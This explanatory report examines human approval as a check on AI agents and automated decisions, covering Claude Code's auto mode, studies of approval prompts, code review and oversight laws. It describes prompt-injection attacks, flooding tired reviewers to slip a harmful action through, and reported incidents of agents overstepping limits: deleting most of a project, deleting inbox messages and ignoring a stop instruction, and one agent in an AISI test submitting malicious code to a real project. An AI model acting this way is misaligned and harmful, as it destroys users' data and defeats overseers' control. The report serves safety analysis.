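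In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm (D in the formula is small), because the agent can try something else without interrupting anyone. The reviewer can therefore be stricter than a person could be without annoying colleagues.

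### The study of 1,053 paid testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts.

Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers refused 143 of these commands and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic also reports how many only one of them caught, from which the rest of this table follows:

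| Planted dangerous commands | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If the person and the machine had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the machine alone, or one extra catch for about every 175 dangerous commands.

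Manually approving every command in addition to using auto mode takes a lot of the user's time and adds little safety. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. The user would have to answer about 175,000 prompts, which would take more than 240 hours, to stop one dangerous command that auto mode had missed.

The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of the 116 that auto mode missed. Their mistakes were therefore not independent of auto mode's, perhaps because some commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

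The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Habituation could explain the fall, as it does with browser warnings. But people who approve quickly may get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of the gap between them and auto mode, and showing them fewer prompts would not have closed it. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, almost every prompt they saw was harmless, and a dangerous command can be hard to recognise at a glance.

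### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published the results. The testers had nothing at stake, since they were working on someone else's project in an artificial environment. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt, so careful users may catch more than the testers' 13.6%. They would have to catch more than six times that share to match auto mode in this test.

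The test favored auto mode in two ways. First, the planted commands were clearly dangerous from their text, which is what the reviewer reads. Second, the 89% counts commands blocked at the first attempt, but in normal use the agent may then ask the user to approve them, and the user may agree. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the reviewer should never allow, even if the user asks for them, including sending code or secrets to outsiders.

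Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm each session had caused and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

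Real users had something to lose in these sessions, which is an advantage over the tester study. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and the comparison could change if the safety systems flagged one kind of session more often. For example, if they flagged 1% of auto mode sessions and 0.3% of manual ones, serious harm would appear in 24 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions and 19 of every 100,000 manual ones.

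Users also chose which mode to use. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Developers who follow this advice will use manual approval for their riskiest work, which could make manual approval look worse than it is.

The tester study is therefore better evidence that people miss dangerous commands than of how much harm auto mode prevents. The gap it found is too large to dismiss as a product of the artificial setting, but auto mode's exact advantage in ordinary work is unknown.

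### Commands that look harmless

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test where it was less clear what the user had authorised. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation.

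One reason is that 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode does not review. An agent that lacks the expected command for deleting a resource may get the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions the reviewer examined, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed.

Ji and colleagues note that their tasks differ from ordinary work, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. They tested an early version in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. They also didn't test people on the same actions, so the result does not show that human approval would have done better.

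A command can also be dangerous without looking dangerous. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it does, and in some projects it may delete the source code. Neither a person nor a program can tell which it will do from the command alone.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this problem in *Shall We Approve?*. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox without internet access. It records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, then gives an AI reviewer a short report. If the reviewer objects, Caper undoes the file changes.

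Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. They then compared auto mode with Caper inside Claude Code, using the same AI model as the reviewer for both. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked the command in 2% of the harmless versions, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

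In Wu and colleagues' set-up, a reviewer that saw the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without a report and 1% with one. The report made a strict reviewer usable, much as a separate record of the correct amount would have helped the people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment.

Caper's own designers ran this test, and none of the harmful tools tried to detect the sandbox or delay the damage. Some useful commands also have to reach the internet, and restoring files cannot undo what they do there. Still, the result suggests a better fix for auto mode than restoring user approval, because the user would be reading the same uninformative command.

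### Hidden instructions from attackers

Attackers can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

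In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's article, the software developer Simon Willison agrees that people cannot usefully approve every few steps. But he notes that auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, and he asks for more independent evidence on hidden instructions. His example is a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that also steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this command, since it would look routine.

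Software can at least be tested, improved and tested again. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created artificial attacks on auto mode and shared some of them with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks it had not shared, and found that the overall miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. An organisation can also test its users by planting dangerous commands, but it cannot give them all the same improvement.

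### When people refused more

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much higher catch rates. In the preregistered study, 113 American adults who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

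The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed only the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Yan's study | Asked about every action | AI model reviewed first | User's own rules |
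|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions shown to participants | 238 of 238 | 308 of 308 | 199 of 245 |
| Share of those that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

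When people in Yan's study were shown every action, they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study. Several differences between the studies could help explain the gap. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's participants had no other work to do and made all their decisions in just over two minutes. They had also just answered questions about what they would allow an assistant to do.

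The prompts were also easier to understand than a coding agent's. Anyone can decide whether to let an assistant post publicly that they are travelling, but a developer may need a minute to work out what a long command will do.

The two studies also measured different things. Anthropic planted commands that a careful user would almost certainly refuse, but a reasonable person might welcome some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study. Of the people who saw every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Yan counted approving the call as a miss, though many participants may have considered it helpful.

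### When the machine warned and the person decided

The AI model in Yan's study flagged all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 required ones. If its decisions had been final, it would have stopped all ten. Returning the decision to people let most of the required actions through, but people also approved 46.1% of the unrequested ones.

This helps explain why a machine looks so much better in Anthropic's study, where its block counted as a catch. In Yan's study, a flag only produced another prompt. Auto mode could lose some of its advantage in the same way whenever the agent responds to a block by asking the user for permission.

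Participants in the second group saw only ten prompts, seven of which concerned unrequested actions, but they did not catch a larger share of those actions than the people who saw all 18 prompts. The small difference between the groups could be chance. Removing eight prompts may matter little before people have had time to tire, so we can't tell from this study what effect it would have after a long day.

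The participants who set their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions open. Even for private data, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones. They could not have known this in advance, and it is hard to choose a rule that will be right for every future case.

When prompted, participants in this group approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. They may have felt safer because they had already set rules, but Yan could not establish the reason. The comparison is also imperfect because people who chose "never" did not see the prompts and may have been more cautious. Yan recruited some members of the group that approved two thirds later instead of assigning them at random, but the result was similar without these later recruits.

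### Clearer prompts and tired reviewers

A prompt can also fail because it leaves out earlier steps. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks to send. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. People who saw a short conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 24.2% among people whose prompt repeated the user's original restriction and spelled out the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps. This second group also approved fewer of the legitimate requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%).

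Most of the improvement came from having more information. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference could be chance. The study was exploratory, and half of the requests were unsafe, so its rates would probably not carry over to ordinary work. The fuller prompt also doubled the typical decision time, from about 16 seconds to 33, which would be acceptable for a few important decisions a day but not for a hundred.

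The number of prompts therefore matters as well as their content. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after n reviews is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65 or more. Turan applied this to 125 possible agent actions that software had scored for risk. When the software passed all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it passed on the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest, 42% got through.

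An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones, much as attackers flood a phone with sign-in requests. In Turan's model, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success if the software passed most of them to the reviewer.

These results follow from the assumed formula, which Turan did not fit to human data. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so a formula that starts at 100% greatly overstates how well people in their position review commands. The formula may suit a specialist whose only job is to review a small number of actions. Research on supervising untrusted AI models also treats expert human review as scarce and directs it to the most suspicious actions.

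*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports another simulation, in which the best policy changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. A rule that silences prompts at random, or the kind that most annoys the user, could remove the useful ones.

### Damage without approval

Removing prompts without replacing them can cause serious damage. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, who switched off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

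Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. We can't tell from the reports whether agents are more dangerous with or without approval prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without trouble.

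Telling an agent to ask first does not create a reliable approval step. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only part of the agent's input, and no separate software blocked the deletions until she approved them.

Sandboxes provide that kind of enforcement, but Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or too loose to prevent damage. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tests, and the software then offered to run the command without protection. After enough of these offers, users may turn the sandbox off altogether, as the Cursor user did with the protection against deletion.

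Another option is to let the agent make changes but hold them until the user accepts them, as Zhong and colleagues' file system YoloFS does. YoloFS also shows the agent what each command did, so that the agent can reverse its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and corrected it in eight, and the user could still have rejected the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

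This turns many small approvals into one review at the end, when the user can see the results. It works only if someone does that review carefully. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS without a final human review and found that 35.3% of their tasks with hidden damage still ended in harm. They also point out that no file system can take back a password once the agent has sent it to someone else.

Fixed limits are therefore most valuable for passwords, private data and internet access. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for fixed limits on files, internet access and the running of programs, instead of relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Willison similarly wants to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. For example, an agent that fixes a website's layout can work on a copy without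 customer records, so a tired user or a mistaken reviewer cannot expose those records.

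## Human review of software changes

Code review is an approval step in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it is added. The reviewer can accept the change, refuse it or ask for corrections. Formal code reviews date from the 1970s, when programmers met to inspect code together. Most organisations now use a lighter process, in which reviewers read the change on their own and comment on the lines they question.

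A person reviewing a software change has more information and time than a developer deciding whether to approve a single command from an AI agent. The reviewer sees the whole change, can come back to it the next day, and can run it on an isolated computer to see what it does. But a change may contain hundreds of lines, and one bad line can expose every customer's password.

### How many planted flaws reviewers find

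In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 volunteers to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years' professional experience. Each version of the code contained one of two security flaws, but the researchers did not mention security at first.

Both flaws arose because the code didn't check what a user had typed. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. The other let users enter a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which they could exploit. After the first review, the researchers revealed that the code contained a security flaw, but not what or where it was, and anyone who had missed it could look again.

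| Result | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The two flaws have the same underlying cause, so the gap probably reflects how familiar reviewers are with each. Participants often said they had spotted the SQL injection because it was common or they had seen it before. Carelessness doesn't explain why so many missed the unchecked number, since 56% of the people who reviewed that version found an ordinary programming error that the researchers had also planted. Finding this error may have hindered some of them, as eight said they had mistaken it for the security flaw.

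The warning helped almost half of the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number. A reminder is much more useful to reviewers who know a flaw but were thinking about something else than to those who would not recognise it.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) gave 150 reviewers 160 lines of code for registering users of a web service. Some reviewers knew from the start that they should look for security problems. The code wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

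The researchers gave one group no instructions about security and told the other three to focus on it. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist of either 22 general questions or seven chosen to suit the code.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the passwords in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
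| Focus on security, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with seven questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction raised the share of flaws found from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who received it were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, although both covered the planted flaws.

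Telling one reviewer to look for security problems also appears to catch more of them than adding a second reviewer without that instruction. Even if two uninstructed reviewers missed problems independently, at least one would find the passwords in the log only about 6% of the time, compared with 46% for one instructed reviewer. For the outdated method, the figures would be 38% and 61%.

Some reviewers without the instruction thought security was somebody else's job. One who missed the outdated method wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." This loss of care is part of A in the formula. The only reviewer without the instruction who noticed the passwords in the log worked at a bank that regularly sent staff warnings about this kind of mistake.

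The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and the code was unfamiliar to them. Developers who know a program well may notice more flaws, or may miss some because they trust a colleague. Every version of the code contained a flaw, so neither experiment could measure how often reviewers reject a sound change. People who look harder for security problems may also raise more false alarms.

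The instruction might lose its effect if it appeared at the top of every review. An organisation could instead assign one reviewer to check security, and choose someone who knows the less familiar flaws. Two security engineers who tried the second task before the main experiment each found both flaws.

Research on real projects is less clear, and the findings below don't establish what share of flaws reviewers catch. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Results from Chromium, the open-source basis for Chrome, contradicted earlier findings that more reviews and reviewers improve security. Another study found that only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws.

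### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

Programmers usually leave flaws like these by accident, but a reviewer may also have to reject harmful code that someone submits on purpose. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that one agent tried to get malicious code accepted by a real open-source project. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it.

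AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It ran the challenge 122 times and found unauthorised actions in 10 runs, but no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

According to AISI, a member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer. Outsiders could not have helped in this way with a prompt about a single command, because only the user sees it.

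AISI credits human review and good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but judges that several attempts came close to succeeding, with the outcome "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". This reading is reasonable because one refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such a change, and an attacker who fails at one project can try others, as with repeated sign-in requests.

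### How an engineer found the xz backdoor

Code review offers even less protection when the saboteur is a trusted member of the project. XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in versions of the Linux operating system. In 2024, one of its developers added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that use the software. The developer was already merging code into the project by then, according to Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024).

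Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, came across the backdoor while running performance tests; the approval step had not exposed it. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) says he had noticed over several weeks that logins were using a lot of processing power and that a testing tool was reporting errors. He first suspected a problem with one version of Linux, then traced it to XZ Utils. The sabotaged version had not yet spread widely.

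Like Citibank with the Revlon payment, Freund found the problem by looking at what had happened instead of rereading what someone had approved. He did not need to trust the developer or understand every line of the change. But nobody had assigned him to look for sabotage, and Reuters quotes him as saying, "We got unreasonably lucky here."

Organisations can make this kind of check less dependent on luck by running each new version of a program in isolation and comparing its behaviour with the previous version's. A sudden increase in processing time or an unexpected network connection would give a reviewer a reason to investigate. The comparison would catch only sabotage that affects something the test measures, so it would supplement code review without replacing it.

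### When AI doubles the number of changes

As AI writes more code, people have more changes to review. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in accepted changes per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

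| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that a reviewer approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes that AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

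The number of changes without a human reviewer grew faster than their share of all changes, because the total also rose. Out of every 100 changes before the target, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026 there were roughly 310 changes for each of those 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human reviewer, nine times as many as before.

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A careful reviewer may approve a change without comment because they found nothing to criticise, but this pattern suggests that reviewers had little extra attention to give and handled most of the additional changes by simply approving them.

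### What the reversed changes can show

The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, which suggests that reviewers had not begun letting through many more faulty changes. The number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but the number of changes rose faster. After submitting an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

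He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some harm. Developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem, and a password in an error log may go unnoticed for years. The company may also have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written, which would make AI-written code look better in comparisons with other code.

The results may have stayed stable because AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the human reviews that disappeared had prevented few reversals. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the company expanded AI review as human review declined. The results show no sign of obvious damage from losing those human reviews, but they don't show that the remaining ones were unnecessary.

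People still engaged with AI-written code to some extent. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a final decision. They did not go through more rounds of review, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

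This company was unusually favourable to AI because it paid for coding tools without limiting their use and many of its projects were new. Other companies may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers, or they may have weaker AI review to rely on.

### Review in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects used in AI research and development. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, a share that had held steady since early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

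People who ran many agents had much less of their work reviewed. The share of their changes that another person reviewed fell below 30%. That share was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so working habits that predate the agents probably explain part of the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who were not responsible for the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, whereas the pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. The lighter scrutiny is worrying because people who know a program less well have more trouble recognising when AI has misunderstood it. It may be less serious if these contributors were mostly making small corrections.

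He and his colleagues recommend that organisations set targets for depth of review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. For example, a company could exempt documentation fixes so that reviewers can focus on code that handles passwords or payments.

### Extra sign-off at Amazon

Another possible response is to require approval from someone more senior. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would do this after a series of outages on its shopping site (summarised in Rogelberg 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff in an email that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

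Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement. In a statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages, according to Fortune (2026). The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the later one did not. The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to play down the role of AI, or that someone had corrected a mistake.

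There is better evidence that Amazon added reviews without singling out AI. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them. As described, the rule applied to changes to those systems whether or not AI had helped make them, so it does not necessarily contradict Amazon's denial.

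The Stack reports that Amazon's cloud computing division had already introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to systems that customers use) after a smaller outage in December 2025. The company denied that AI had caused the outage and blamed an engineer's role that had broader permissions than expected. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem on its own.

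None of these accounts gives figures showing whether the extra reviews reduced outages. Their value would depend on what the reviewer knew. A senior engineer familiar with the current system might have recognised that the wiki's advice was outdated, but someone who checked the change against the same wiki would have approved the mistake. Senior approval also takes up the time of the engineers who are hardest to replace, and if AI doubles the number of changes, their review queue may double too.

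Amazon's own explanations support tighter limits as well as more reviewers. Amazon says its systems allowed the engineer's error to affect more than it should have, and it blamed the December outage on excessive permissions. Narrower permissions would have restricted what the engineer could change in December. Releasing a change to a small share of customers first would limit the damage from an error that every reviewer missed.

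## Laws that require a human to approve automated decisions

Amazon could choose between adding reviewers and tightening permissions. Organisations that use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical cover have less choice, because some laws require a human to take part. The harmful action in these cases is a wrong decision about a person, such as refusing to pay for a test that a patient needed.

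### What the laws demand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Ben Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the word "solely" leaves a loophole, because under a literal reading an organisation can avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities responded to the loophole by saying that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and Britain's regulator added that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

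The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Under the current text of the human oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Companies must also provide the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

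Under most of Article 14, it may be enough for a person to monitor a system and be able to stop it, without approving each decision. The exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

According to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, two people must check a match because a wrong one can do serious harm. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. If both look at the same two photographs, they may make the same mistake. The check would be more independent if one of them looked for other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border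 control or asylum, where a wrong match can deprive someone of their freedom.

None of Article 14 applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, as Cooley explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026). A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU legislative process in July, Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports.

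California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, comes closer to requiring human approval. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* reports that insurers may use AI to review claims, but only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may decide what is medically necessary. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) adds that the professional must make an individual decision for each patient. The California State Senate website says the duty covers decisions to deny, delay or change care, which directs doctors' time to the decisions that could leave a patient without treatment.

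Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader call for human control on 30 November 2026, saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was worried about AI that could improve itself without human direction, and wanted the G20 countries to agree on four safeguards. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. This is closer to monitoring than to approval, and a government could pursue it without requiring a person to approve each action.

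### Why defenders want a person to decide

One argument for these laws is that doctors can be held accountable in ways that software cannot. A patient can ask a doctor to justify a refusal, and a doctor who refuses care carelessly can face a complaint or lose their licence. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored SB 1120, arguing that denials should come from someone competent to judge the case. Physicians also have an interest in keeping such decisions within their profession, though that does not make the argument wrong.

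Defenders of these laws also appeal to the right to be heard. People often aren't told that software made a decision about them and have no real chance to inspect or challenge it. A human decision-maker can listen to their explanation. This may matter to them even if the outcome stays the same, since people in several studies that Green cites found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

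Human judgement is also needed for exceptions that no rule foresaw. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, studied lending and concluded that this is true of ambiguous credit cases. Suppose an applicant's income fell last year because she was caring for a dying parent, and she has since returned to work. A scoring program may register only the fall, while a loan officer can ask about it. The hospital trial in Philadelphia showed the same need in medicine, since a few patients required the drug combination that the software blocked.

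These arguments hold even if people are no more accurate than software on average, but only if the reviewer has the time, evidence and authority to reach a different result. It is much easier for a law to require a person's signature than to ensure those conditions.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

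Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score, a pattern that is hard to explain as the correction of errors.

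The usual remedies have not worked well either. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, so the awareness that Article 14 calls for may achieve little. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Giving reviewers new facts about the case is different. In the tests of AI coding agents, a report of what a command had actually done helped them a great deal.

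Much of this research measured how accurately people predict an outcome, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. It supports Green's claim that human review is a poor way to correct an algorithm's predictions. It provides less evidence about whether a hearing is fair or whether a person can recognise an unusual case, because few of the experiments let reviewers hear from anyone involved in the case.

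Green's second objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but thought judges' discretion was a sufficient safeguard. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if scores aren't allowed to change sentences, there is no reason to use them, and if they are, the court's doubts about their quality still apply.

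Oversight can also let an institution claim credit for a system's strengths while avoiding blame for its faults. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. When critics objected, the service described the same algorithm as a "second opinion" that staff would review.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, whose work Green draws on, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the organisation that designed or bought the technology, even if that human had little control over what happened.

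Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

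As Green accepts, the investigators were partly to blame, since a tool with that record gives police every reason to check further before arresting anyone. But they had not chosen the tool. If the law treats their review as the main safeguard, it directs attention to whether they were careful and away from whether the police should have bought the system. This weakens the accountability argument for human approval, because the named person who answers for the result may be the wrong person.

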